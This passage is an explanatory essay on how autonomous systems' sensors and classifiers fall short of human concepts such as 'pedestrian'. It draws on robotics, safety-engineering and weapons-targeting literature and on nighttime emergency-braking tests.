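# Mapping human concepts onto machine sensors and algorithms: the mental-model gap in autonomous systems

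## Human concepts, machine representations and mental models

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person steering each movement. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots, robot vacuum cleaners and some military drones. People instruct these machines in ordinary words, such as "stop for pedestrians", "keep off closed roads" or "pick up the apples". Terms like "pedestrian" name human concepts. A human concept is a category as people use it, together with what they know about the things in it, such as that a pedestrian may be a child and may step off the kerb without looking. A machine representation is the set of sensor readings, learned patterns, labels and scores that stand for the concept inside the system. The representation usually matches the concept, but problems arise when the two differ and someone was relying on them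 to match.

This framing comes from two roboticists, Cindy Grimm and William Smart, and a law professor, Woodrow Hartzog. In *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems* (2017), written for a 2018 conference on AI and ethics, they proposed pairing every human statement in a specification with the sensor and algorithm that implement it. They attributed the difficulty more to imprecise human language and expectations than to the technology. They claimed only that the pairing would help people find the level at which a failure arose, and said that complex systems would still behave unpredictably.

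### From a signal to an action

A sensor turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal, which electronics convert into numbers. In a camera, light builds up charge in a piece of silicon, and the camera records how much red, green and blue light reached each pixel. The camera therefore measures the object only indirectly, through the light. For example, a red ball under a white lamp and a white ball under a red lamp can produce the same pixels (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021, *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*).

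A lidar fires a laser pulse, times the echo and computes the distance as d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. If the echo returns after 200 billionths of a second, the surface is 30 metres away. Many thousands of pulses produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, but the points have no labels to show which belong to a lamp post and which to a person. The American robotaxi company Waymo uses lidar for geometry, cameras for street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar for measuring speed and detecting objects through rain, fog or dust, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

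Next, a classifier attaches a name to the numbers. A classifier is a program that developers have trained on examples, usually ones that people labelled by hand. Given a new pattern, it returns a label and a score, such as "pedestrian, 0.92". The score reflects how strongly the pattern resembles the training examples with that label. It does not mean that 92 out of 100 such objects are pedestrians, unless the developers have checked the scores against what was really there. Developers must choose a threshold score above which the machine acts. Raising the threshold produces more misses, where the machine fails to act on something that fits the human concept, while lowering it produces more false alarms, where the machine acts on something that doesn't. As long as some non-pedestrians score higher than some pedestrians, no threshold can eliminate both kinds of error.

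An autonomous vehicle needs to follow objects over time as well as label them. Tracking software links detections from successive moments into a single object with a speed and a direction. Prediction software extends the track a few seconds into the future, and a planner compares possible movements and picks one for the motors to carry out. Errors at one stage can affect the stages after it. For example, labelling a cyclist as a parked car can lead to a bad prediction, and so a bad plan, even when the position is accurate to the centimetre.

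AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 Waymo talk still divides the work into perception, prediction and planning, but these categories describe the software less well than they used to. Early developers wrote separate modules to find pedestrians, track cars and handle traffic lights, and Waymo has since merged such modules into fewer, larger learned models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and "embeddings", long lists of learned numbers that have no names in human language. A second component, a model trained on images and text, deals with rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, this component can prompt the car to turn round even if the lane beside the fire is physically clear. A third predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, which a separate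 layer checks before the car follows it.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds much the same approach in how Tesla and the British firm Wayve describe their own systems. In the older design, an engineer could point to the module that represented "pedestrian". That concept is harder to locate in an embedding, and a system that goes straight from pixels to steering commands need not contain a pedestrian label at all. Waymo keeps explicit representations of objects alongside its embeddings partly because they make the driving easier to check.

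### The apple-picking robot

Grimm's Brookings commentary, *The danger of anthropomorphic language in robotic AI systems*, illustrates the problem with a much simpler machine. A manager wants a robot that can see an apple on a table, pick it up and put it in a basket. To pass the manager's test, the robot must do this with at least 80% of the apples, without bruising them. The developers write software that searches a camera image for red pixels forming a rough circle. The software estimates the circle's position from two successive images. The arm then moves the gripper there, closes the fingers and lifts.

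This may work well on a table of red apples. But if somebody walks up in a shirt with a picture of a hot-air balloon on it, the robot drives its gripper at the person. The error would baffle a manager who had heard only that the robot "sees apples", but it wouldn't surprise someone who had read the software description. Mistaking the balloon for an apple is a false alarm, and failing to detect a green apple on the same table would be a miss.

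A robot needs a numerical definition of even a simple concept like "red". Grimm gives the example of the pixel value (232, 3, 3), which a manager wouldn't think to specify in an order. Smart and colleagues point out that wherever developers draw the boundary, the robot classifies a shade just outside it as "not red", exactly as it does blue.

The circle rule is deliberately crude. A classifier trained on millions of photographs would confuse balloons with apples far less often, but it would still use a stand-in for the concept, matching images to the pixel patterns in pictures that people had labelled "apple". Grimm notes that most such pictures show the fruit in good light and from ordinary angles, so the match can fail in a dim room or from an odd viewpoint. The training would include nothing about an apple's weight or taste.

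Grimm attributes much of the manager's surprise to the verb "see". When people hear that someone sees an apple, they assume that person knows that apples crunch and grow on trees, and can tell a real one from a painting. "Recognise" creates the same problem because it implies prior acquaintance with the object. "Detect" implies much less. It suggests a person pointing a sensor at an object until the sensor gives a signal, and it prompts questions a buyer ought to ask, such as which sensor the robot has and when that sensor is known to fail. Grimm recommends writing that the robot "detects an object that has the appearance of an apple".

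The clumsy wording is useful, but a careful verb doesn't make up for an imprecise noun. Smart and colleagues explain that a phone's face detector finds groups of pixel values that tend to occur when a face is in view. Most such detectors also respond to a face on a poster, so a museum's night-patrol robot told to photograph anyone it meets might photograph the portraits. Grimm argues from cases like these and reports no test of whether buyers who read "detect" predict a robot's behaviour better than buyers who read "see".

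### Mental models, and the system as it is

The manager had a mental model, a person's internal picture of how something works, which the person uses to predict what it will do. The modern form of the idea comes from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on the model first. An engineer, for example, can conclude that a bridge will bear a train without building several bridges and sending a train over each. Craik also recognized that a model must break down at some point because it differs from what it imitates.

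Donald Norman, an influential researcher in human-computer interaction, distinguished the designers' conceptual model of a product from the mental models its users build. Schulz, in *From Mental Models to Algorithmic Imaginaries to Co-Constructive Mental Models*, objects that Norman's scheme lets the developers' view prevail over the users'. This objection is weaker against the version used in safety engineering, in which the designer's model can also be wrong.

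In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson distinguishes the designer's model, the operator's model and the actual system, and expects all three to differ. Designers form their model before the system exists, so they work with ideals and averages. They may assume an average closing time for a valve, while each real valve closes a little faster or slower. The actual system departs from the design during manufacture and keeps changing afterwards. Operators get their model partly from training, which derives from the designer's model, and partly from experience with the actual system.

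Suppose the apple robot's designer pictured average apples under workshop lamps, but the robot on the factory floor has a camera whose colours have drifted. Its operator has watched it pick five hundred apples and noticed that it does badly after four in the afternoon, but has never seen it near a patterned shirt. The designer's and operator's mental models each contain something the other lacks. Leveson points out that operators who depart from the instructions get credit for doing their job if they turn out to be right, but get the blame if they turn out to be wrong, even if their model was reasonable given the information they had.

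Operators keep their mental models up to date through feedback, some of which comes from experiment, because people occasionally have to cross the limits of safe behaviour to find out where they are. Designers who take the operator "out of the loop" remove that chance to learn. Software can make a mental model outdated in a way that valves did not, because it can change everywhere at once. Waymo continually retrains its driving software and puts each improved version on the road once it passes the company's safety checks, so a passenger's well-founded mental model of the car may describe a version that is no longer in use.

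### Two halves of the gap

The mental-model gap is the difference between what people think a system perceives and understands and what it actually represents. The gap has two parts. The machine's representation differs from the human concept, and people have a wrong picture of that representation. The case of the manager and the balloon shirt involves both, but either can occur without the other, and fixing one may leave the other unchanged.

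The developer who wrote the circle rule knows what the gripper will do, and so stays out of reach or wears a plain shirt. That knowledge closes the human half of the gap, but the machine's half is unchanged because the rule is still no closer to the concept of an apple. This understanding gets harder to reach as systems grow. Smart and colleagues compare a thermostat, which engineers can describe with three parameters, with an image-recognising network that has millions, and they concede that even very experienced developers can struggle to work out how sensors, software and learning will combine.

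People can also misunderstand a device whose representation is close to their own concept. A household thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. Its measure of "68 degrees" is close to what the family means by the phrase, and the device works as its makers intended. Yet Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held a "valve theory", in which a higher setting makes heat flow faster, as opening a tap further does with water. One well-educated man, "Bill", compared the dial to a car's accelerator and said that in a cold house he might turn it up high to get a lot of air out fast. If the furnace runs at a single speed, this doesn't heat the house any faster.

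Kempton's evidence was thin in places. He drew on general interviews with 30 Michigan households and closer interviews with 12 people, and compared them with automatic records of thermostat settings from 26 houses in New Jersey. In one of those houses, someone adjusted the thermostat almost every waking hour, as a person with a valve theory might. Kempton could not interview that family, and he acknowledged that they might simply have disagreed about the temperature. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a later study of British heating, also found distinct and inaccurate models, though not all of them fitted Kempton's categories.

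Two of his observations apply well beyond heating. He thought the valve theory might serve people perfectly well from day to day, since a wrong theory does harm only when it gives a wrong prediction and something depends on that prediction. And Bill, who felt that turning the dial up high was sinful, sometimes set it only to the temperature he eventually wanted and put up with the cold until the house reached it. He then behaved just like someone with the correct theory, so watching what people do with a machine can fail to reveal what they believe about it.

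### Who knows what

Grimm and colleagues divide the people involved with an autonomous system into developers, procurers and users, according to what they do and know. Developers build the sensors and algorithms. They know how a component works and where it fails, but pay little attention to the specific tasks it will be used for. Procurers assemble components for a task. They understand the task and the technology well enough to connect them, but need not be expert in either. Users operate the resulting system. They know their own work thoroughly, but are not expected to know much about the technology.

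In this scheme, procurers deal with both users and developers, but users and developers do not deal with each other. Users therefore learn only second-hand, if at all, what a developer knows about the system's limits, such as that laser scanners have trouble with glass and thin table legs. Requirements also get lost on their way to the developers. The manager who ordered the apple robot thinks "pick up" and "don't bruise" obviously imply "don't drop", but the developers do not make that inference unless somebody writes it down. The roles can overlap, as at Waymo, which develops its driving software and also runs the taxi service that uses it.

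That chain leaves out bystanders. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, extends Leveson's scheme to the other people a system affects, who form their own models of how it behaves and how far they can depend on it. A pedestrian at a crossing has to predict what an approaching driverless car will do, and the visitor in the balloon shirt has to do the same without knowing it. Neither has had training or seen a manual, but they can go by how the machine looks and moves, and by what a human in its place would do.

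Developers and procurers can at least tell the others where they intend the system to work. Engineers call the stated conditions (roads, weather, speed, light) the operational design domain. For the apple robot, it might be red apples on a bare table, under steady indoor light, with nobody in reach of the arm. Within those limits the circle rule could be adequate, since a representation only has to agree with the human concept in the cases the machine will meet. According to Grimm and colleagues, the data used to test the software define the conditions under which developers should expect people to use it.

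The idea is now part of regulation for driverless vehicles. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, the draft required manufacturers to describe the domain by its geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. These are also human concepts. A car that must stay out of heavy rain needs a machine representation of heavy rain, which can be wrong in the same ways as the one for an apple.

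## Theoretical accounts of why the mismatch arises

The apple-picking robot fails partly because its developers chose a crude proxy, which better programmers could improve. Programming can't fix other mismatches, because the sensor readings don't capture the difference people care about. Set notation can distinguish the two cases.

### Concepts as sets of situations

Let C be the set of situations that fall under a human concept, such as all those with a pedestrian in the road. Let s be the map from situations to readings, so that s(x) is the sensor output in situation x. Let A be the readings the machine accepts, meaning those on which it acts. The machine then acts in every situation whose reading lies in A, and these situations make up a set M:

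M = {x : s(x) ∈ A}

A false alarm occurs when the machine detects a situation that the human concept doesn't cover, and a miss occurs when it fails to detect one that the concept does cover. Developers choose the algorithm hoping to make the situations the machine detects match those the concept covers, but the sensors limit how close the match can be.

Roboticists describe a sensor by which situations produce the same reading. *Virtual Reality for Robots* (2019) gives the example of a proximity sensor that returns "true" within five centimetres of a wall and "false" everywhere else. This sensor sorts all the robot's possible positions into two groups, and its output cannot distinguish positions within a group. A stronger sensor divides the situations more finely, but *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) notes that several situations still typically share a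 reading.

Suppose two situations give the same reading but only one of them is in C. If the reading is in A, the machine acts in both, and one action is a false alarm. If the reading is outside A, the machine acts in neither and misses the one in C. Because the software gets identical input both times, no algorithm can reliably get both right, however much computing power or training data it has. M can therefore equal C only if situations that give the same reading are always either all in C or all outside it.

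A camera cannot distinguish a red ball under a white lamp from a white ball under a red lamp. It also cannot distinguish a face from a good photograph of a face if it takes a single still image. A depth sensor would distinguish the face from the photograph, since a photograph is flat. It would not distinguish a person from a mannequin, though a heat sensor might. Each added sensor resolves only some of these ambiguities.

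A "reading" can also include everything the machine has sensed so far, and moving around often helps it tell two situations apart. A robot that drives past a portrait never sees the back of the head, as it could with a real person. Some pairs of situations remain indistinguishable even with movement and a full sensing history. *Equivalent Environments and Covering Spaces for Robots* (2024) describes how to construct differently shaped environments that a given sensor cannot distinguish. One example is a robot that follows a wall and senses only what is very close to it.

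### When the readings are noisy

A sensor's response varies from moment to moment, so the same kind of object produces a range of readings. Suppose a sensor detects a weak, medium or strong echo, and the machine must use it to decide whether the object ahead is a pedestrian or a signpost.

| | Weak echo | Medium echo | Strong echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Signpost | 10% | 30% | 60% |

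The total variation distance (TV) between the two rows is half the sum of the absolute differences in each column, which here is (0.5 + 0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. If pedestrians and signposts are equally common, the lowest error rate any method can reach is (1 − TV)/2, or 25% in this example. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (Nielsen, 2014) derives this identity. If the two rows were identical, TV would be 0 and the machine could do no better than a coin toss. Perfect accuracy requires a TV of 1, which means that the two kinds of object have essentially no readings in common.

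Pedestrians and signposts are rarely equally common, and the general version of the formula takes their relative frequency into account. If only one object in a hundred is a pedestrian, an object that returns a weak echo is still far more likely to be a signpost. The rule with the fewest errors is therefore never to report a pedestrian, which is right 99% of the time but misses every pedestrian.

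Nobody wants that car, because a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Nielsen's formula can weight the two errors differently, but people have to choose the weights, because no sensor reading can determine them. If they count a miss as 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to brake for weak and medium echoes. The car then misses 10% of pedestrians and brakes for 40% of signposts.

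The same reasoning extends from labels to actions. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) start from the dispute between Tesla's camera-only approach and Waymo's larger set of sensors, and ask whether there is a collision rate that a car with only cameras could never beat, whatever its software. They prove an upper limit on how well any controller can perform with a given sensor, even a neural network with billions of parameters. The limit depends on how much the sensor's readings reveal about the surroundings and on how well the robot could do without them. If the gap between obstacles is always in the same place, a drone can fly a fixed path through it with an extremely poor sensor. If the gap moves from flight to flight, a poor sensor may limit how well the drone can fly.

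They calculated the limit for small problems, such as catching a falling object, but not for cars. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, have since tightened the limit. The earlier method counted sensor information about states that a good controller would avoid anyway. On a simple problem with a known answer, the new lower limit on cost reached over 80% of the true optimum at moderate noise. A street is much harder than either of their two test problems.

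### Target profiles: the landmine

A landmine is about the simplest machine to which this analysis applies. Richard Moyes analysed landmines in *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. A target profile, A in the notation above, is a pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. Many landmines respond to weight, some torpedoes to a ship's sound, and some anti-armour weapons to the shape of a heat source.

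Moyes describes an anti-personnel mine that explodes under more than 10 kg and an anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kg. Suppose an army wants to hit only enemy combatants. The loads in this table are only illustrative.

| On the pressure plate | Load | Mine set at 10 kg | Mine set at 150 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier on patrol | 80 kg | Explodes, as intended | Miss |
| Farmer | 80 kg | False alarm | No explosion, correctly |
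| Child | 25 kg | False alarm | No explosion, correctly |
| Farmer's tractor | 1,000 kg | False alarm | False alarm |

The mine cannot distinguish combatants from civilians by weight, because the soldier and the farmer both register 80 kg. With a threshold below 80 kg, it kills both. With a threshold of 80 kg or above, it spares the farmer and the child but also the soldier. A narrow band of weights or a more accurate spring would fail for the same reason.

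Better sensors would split that group, since a camera might pick out a uniform or a rifle. But Maya Brehm argues in *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note for Article 36, that detecting a firearm would not make the person holding it a lawful target, even in combination with clothing, gestures, height and location. The law of war protects civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. It also protects soldiers who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because they are surrendering, captured, unconscious or wounded. A soldier who decides to surrender can therefore leave the set C while wearing the same uniform and weighing the same 80 kg. A human soldier also has imperfect senses and will sometimes be unable to tell. But the law requires a human in doubt to presume that the person is protected, and a human can often wait or look again.

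A target profile can be an exact match if C does not split any group of readings, so Moyes's description of a profile as "always only an approximation of intent" is slightly too strong as a general rule. Moyes accepts that a weapon tuned to the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships might come close to an exact match. The weight-triggered mine is close to the worst case.

The number of errors also depends on which situations arise. Moyes imagines a commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles and uses a weapon that homes in on engine heat. This target profile may be good enough on a battlefield with no civilian traffic, but on a shared road the weapon could hit mostly civilians. An operational design domain applies the same principle by limiting the situations the machine encounters without changing A. Brehm sees a danger in relying on such restrictions for weapons. Once an army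 has declared an area off limits, people inside it may have to show that they are not targets, even though the burden of proof should be on the attacker.

Moyes warns against testing a weapon like the one in the engine example only on armoured vehicles and then telling commanders that it targets armoured vehicles. Tests that use only members of C can reveal misses but not false alarms.

### Proxies and learned rules

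The mine's designer at least measures weight directly, but robot developers usually have no sensor for the property they want, as with the colour of the red ball. They have to infer it using assumptions that, as Smart and colleagues point out, they often leave unstated. For example, a detector for people in red shirts may assume white light. If the developers had written that in the specification, a buyer could have predicted that the detector would pick out white shirts under a red lamp and might miss a red one under a blue lamp. A person-shaped object draped in red cloth could also trigger the detector, and a note about lighting would not help a buyer predict that.

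Learned rules add a separate difficulty because nobody can write down A. Anyone can state the mine's rule in a few words, but a neural network's boundary between the images it accepts and those it rejects depends on millions of learned numbers, and people find that boundary mainly by trying images. Smart and colleagues contrast this with classical control theory, which can guarantee that a small change in a reading will have a predictable effect over a stated range. They write that nobody can predict how a small change will affect a network without having seen that exact change before.

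Neural networks usually treat similar images similarly, or they would be useless on any photograph outside their training set, but they generally come with no guarantee of doing so. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives a made-up but realistic example in which a system scores an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, the score is 26%, with 67% for a road sign. Experiments are needed to establish how often real systems do this.

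Smart and colleagues also argued that a robot could match human reliability only if developers encoded people's background knowledge, for instance that shirts are made of cloth and tend to have people in them. They thought this impossible because people have too much of this knowledge and struggle to put it into words. Their argument has weakened since 2021, because models trained on images and text pick up a great deal of such knowledge without anyone encoding it. The indistinguishability argument still applies to these models, since background knowledge can make one explanation of a reading more probable than another but can't add information to the reading.

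### Four types of failure

Failures can also originate outside the machine. Smart and colleagues divide failures into four types, according to what somebody failed to find out or pass on. They developed the scheme for courts to identify fault, but it also helps explain why failures happen. Their main example is a robot that patrols a warehouse at night, with orders to approach and question anyone it meets.

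A syntactic failure is a failure to identify objects or their properties. For example, moonlight might change the colours in the camera image so that the robot doesn't detect a person standing in front of it.

In a semantic failure, the software does not capture what people meant. For example, a security robot might correctly detect a passer-by through the window, then leave the building to question them, or it might question the same night-shift worker every time they meet. A human guard knows not to do either without being told, and also knows how close to stand when talking to a stranger. The robot's software has to specify that distance, and the right distance may be different in the United States and Japan.

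A testing failure means the developers left out a necessary test or ran it badly. If they recorded all their test data on moonless nights with few people around, they would not discover that the robot makes mistakes in moonlight or near groups of people.

A warning failure occurs when developers or procurers do not make a machine's limits clear to the people who depend on it. One example is adaptive cruise control, which uses a sensor to measure the distance to whatever is in front. Drivers may think instead that the car "knows" when to slow down. The sensor can fail if the object in front is unusually tall or has glass on the back, and an average driver has no way of guessing this.

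In set notation, C is what the warehouse owner means by "intruder", C′ is what the specification defines, and M is, as before, the set of situations in which the robot acts. Semantic failures make C′ differ from C, and syntactic failures make M differ from C′. After a warning failure, the user has a false picture of M, which is the human half of the mental-model gap. Testing failures leave all of these differences undiscovered.

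Real incidents can fit more than one of these types. In 2015 a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on a floor mat, and paramedics had to help her. Smart and colleagues presume that the robot didn't sense her hair as an obstacle, which would be a syntactic failure. They add that the designers may never have thought about people sleeping on the floor, which is more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas. That could make it a semantic failure (the specification treated the floor as a place without people) or a testing failure. If the designers did know, somebody should have warned her. Smart and colleagues accept that the types are not independent, so their scheme is probably more useful as a set of four questions to ask after an accident than as a way to classify it.

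### The semantic gap and its causes

A separate literature studies the difference between C and C′. Burton and colleagues define the semantic gap as the difference between what people implicitly intend a system to do and the explicit specification engineers use to build it. A semantic failure, as Smart and colleagues use the term, can be a simple mistake in translation. Burton and colleagues focus more on why even careful people can't write a complete specification, and they give three causes.

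One source of the mismatch is the complexity and unpredictability of the surroundings. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) compares five systems, ranging from a thermostat to a self-driving car. The thermostat's input is a temperature that needs no interpretation. A chess robot has to interpret camera images, but the rules of chess never change. A self-driving car must cope with an unpredictable number of other road users, under traffic rules that are hard to formalise. Burton and colleagues add that city traffic will keep changing as new kinds of vehicle appear and people adapt their behaviour to automated cars.

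Another cause is the system itself, which combines several sensors and learned components, may change through use, and has technical limits that affect how it can respond. The third cause is the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. While a human is driving, a specification can leave much to the driver's judgement, but without a driver, somebody has to specify what the car should do in every situation, including those with no completely safe option.

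Their medical example shows all three. AI Clinician is an experimental advisory system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 variables from a patient's electronic record to assign the patient to one of 750 states, then recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The doctors' intention is to cure the patient, while the specification is to choose actions that tend to lead to better-scoring states. The system ignores the patient's history and anything not in the record. A doctor at the bedside may see that a patient already has too much fluid when the system recommends more. As in the indistinguishability argument, two patients in the same state get the same recommendation, even if a doctor would treat them differently.

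All the remedies that Burton and colleagues describe have drawbacks. Developers can restrict a car to mapped districts or particular stretches of motorway, which makes it less useful. They can limit machine learning to narrow tasks and add redundant components, which costs money. They can give decisions back to a human, or have the car pull over when a situation is ambiguous. Developers can also patch individual failures. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, mentions automated cars that got stuck in wet concrete or failed to make way for emergency vehicles, and describes work on software that detects the sound of sirens. The survey objects that every such patch makes the system more complicated, while new unusual situations keep arising.

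### Does machine learning solve the specification problem?

With machine learning, developers can train a network to recognise pedestrians from labelled pictures instead of having to define "pedestrian" themselves. Burton and colleagues argue that this moves the problem from specification to validation, which they call a "no free lunch" effect. In their view, developers no longer have to specify the behaviour they want, but they do have to demonstrate that the network has learned it, and for that they still need to know what they want.

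*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a persistent "specification bottleneck". Mathematical verification needs properties to verify, testing needs pass criteria, and monitoring a system in operation needs conditions to check. But the requirements are scattered across regulations, engineering documents, incident reports and people's unstated expectations. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that turning human intent into something a machine can check has not yet matured into an engineering discipline.

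Moving the problem of defining a concept from specification to validation can make it easier. Specification in the traditional sense needs a rule that covers every case, whereas validation can often rely on judgements about individual cases. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, but very few could write a rule that works for every photograph. For some requirements the judgement is easy. For example, people can establish that a car has hit a pedestrian without a general definition of "pedestrian".

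It is still hard to know whether the right cases were tested, and whether there were enough of them. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a million encounters therefore takes about three million encounters without a failure. Those encounters would also have to be representative of future ones, and the software would have to stay the same. Under ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, developers should keep searching for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour. Burton and McDermid (2023) point out in *Closing the gaps* that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for how many unknown conditions may remain, and they expect that some always will in complex systems.

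The claim also leaves out some specification that happens before validation. People decide whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle is labelled "pedestrian" and how heavily training should penalise a miss. These choices are a specification, but developers may spread it across thousands of labels without ever writing it down. So Burton and colleagues are right that machine learning doesn't solve the problem. It makes recognising ordinary objects a much smaller part of the problem, but it helps far less with concepts such as "suspicious" or "safe to overtake", on which labellers may disagree.

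### The case for judging by outcomes

All of this assumes that M should match C. A sceptic can reject that assumption on three grounds, which are stronger in combination.

Human concepts are themselves vague. Smart and colleagues admit that an apple-shaped hot-air balloon is "still an apple, sort of", and also not an apple. Specialists' concepts are little better defined. Burton and colleagues note that older definitions of sepsis risked covering almost every patient in a hospital, and Brehm acknowledges that lawyers still dispute what counts as direct participation in hostilities. If people can't agree on a concept's boundary, it seems unfair to fault a machine for drawing it elsewhere.

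A machine may also not need human concepts. Two situations that produce the same sensor reading cause trouble only if they call for different actions. A car that cannot distinguish a person from a mannequin in the road can brake for both. *Abstractions for computing all robotic sensors* (2020) describes a computer search for every sensor that would let a robot reach its charging station without hitting a wall or the stairs. Some of the solutions resembled familiar devices, such as GPS or a contact sensor. Others drew distinctions that made no sense to a human but still sufficed for the task. A network that maps pixels directly to steering may work this way. The limit that Majumdar and colleagues proved likewise depends on both the task and the sensor.

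The sceptic therefore concludes that people should judge a system by its results. Human drivers have the right concepts and still kill people when tired, drunk or looking at a phone. If crash records show that a driverless fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do, then holding it back until its categories resemble ours would lead to more deaths.

The point about vagueness is the weakest. A concept can have borderline cases and still have clear ones. The child on the pressure plate is clearly not a combatant, and a car that fails to detect a child on a crossing has made a detection error that has nothing to do with the meaning of "pedestrian". People do disagree about who counts as a combatant, even in cases that matter, but that is hardly a reason to settle the question with a sensor threshold.

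The second point is largely correct about the inside of the machine, but people still use human words to give instructions, write traffic laws and define where a car may drive, so somebody still has to connect "keep off closed roads" to what the machine does. The sensor's limits also still apply to end-to-end learning, because they apply to any function of the readings. There is also less theory about end-to-end systems. Burton and McDermid leave them out of their proposals, saying they would raise many more open issues.

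The argument for judging autonomous systems by their outcomes is harder to rebut. One reply is that a record covers only situations that have already occurred, with the software running at the time. An average can also hide who is affected by the errors, since a fleet could have fewer crashes overall and still be worse for wheelchair users. But a defender of the argument can accept both points and ask for longer and more detailed records.

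Other replies concern more than outcomes. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) builds on two conditions that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven set for a system to count as under human control. Its behaviour must vary with the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, as the mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature. At least one person who designs or uses it must also properly understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The first condition is close to requiring good outcomes in situations that haven't happened yet, so someone who judges systems only by outcomes could accept it. The second requires human understanding, which safety records don't measure. Brehm goes further and argues that killing people by matching them to a profile is wrong in itself, even if the weapon never picks the wrong person.

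These last replies are powerful objections to a weapon that selects people to kill, but they seem weaker against a self-driving taxi, since most passengers and pedestrians would presumably choose a car that is less likely to injure them over one whose workings somebody can explain. Even so, a pedestrian deciding whether to step off the kerb has to predict what a particular car will do, and the fleet's average injury rate doesn't help much with that.

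Theory can't determine how large any of these effects are. The indistinguishability argument proves that an error must occur if both situations arise, but it doesn't show how often they do. Calculating the lowest possible error rate requires measuring the spread of readings from pedestrians and from everything else on a given street. The argument also doesn't show how close today's trained systems come to that limit, or what the person in the passenger seat believes the car can see.

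## Experiments on what machine perception responds to

Experiments can measure how far a machine's responses depart from a human concept. The most informative ones change a single feature that is irrelevant to the concept and record whether the response changes. For example, if a car brakes for a pedestrian in one jacket but not for the same pedestrian in another, its representation of "pedestrian" depends on clothing, while the human concept doesn't.

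Car makers rarely publish their detection software, so outside testers usually have to test the finished car without seeing how the software works. Many of them test automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the system predicts a collision and the driver hasn't reacted. Many new cars have it, and its response is easy to measure.

### Reflective clothing

Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket over black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, similar to those on road workers' clothing. Light towers lit the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux; American federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a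 research body funded by American insurers, published the average speed reductions in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). These are the results with low-beam headlights, where 100% means that the car stopped in time.

| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
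| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it once. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the strips. The Honda also slowed less for white clothing when the light was stronger. On a dark road, the Mazda did better with the reflective jacket than with black clothing, but on a well-lit road it did worse. Some of the smaller differences may be chance, but no single scale of visibility fits these results, even though people think of clothing and street lighting as making someone more or less visible.

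Reflective strips on a person's knees and elbows help human drivers because the strips show how the person moves. In the 1970s the psychologist Gunnar Johansson attached small lights to people's joints and filmed them in the dark. Viewers recognised a walking person almost at once from about a dozen moving dots, and drivers use the same ability when they see the strips.

A car's camera receives the same bright marks, but its software may not combine them into a person. If the classifier was trained mainly on pictures of whole bodies, a few separate bars of light may not resemble any of them. The camera could also cause the problem, because reflective material sends the headlight beam straight back and puts very bright patches next to very dark ones. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, note that ordinary cameras perform poorly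 in low light and, unlike human eyes, struggle with extremes of brightness in one scene. They add that learned models are often over-confident about inputs that were rare in their training data.

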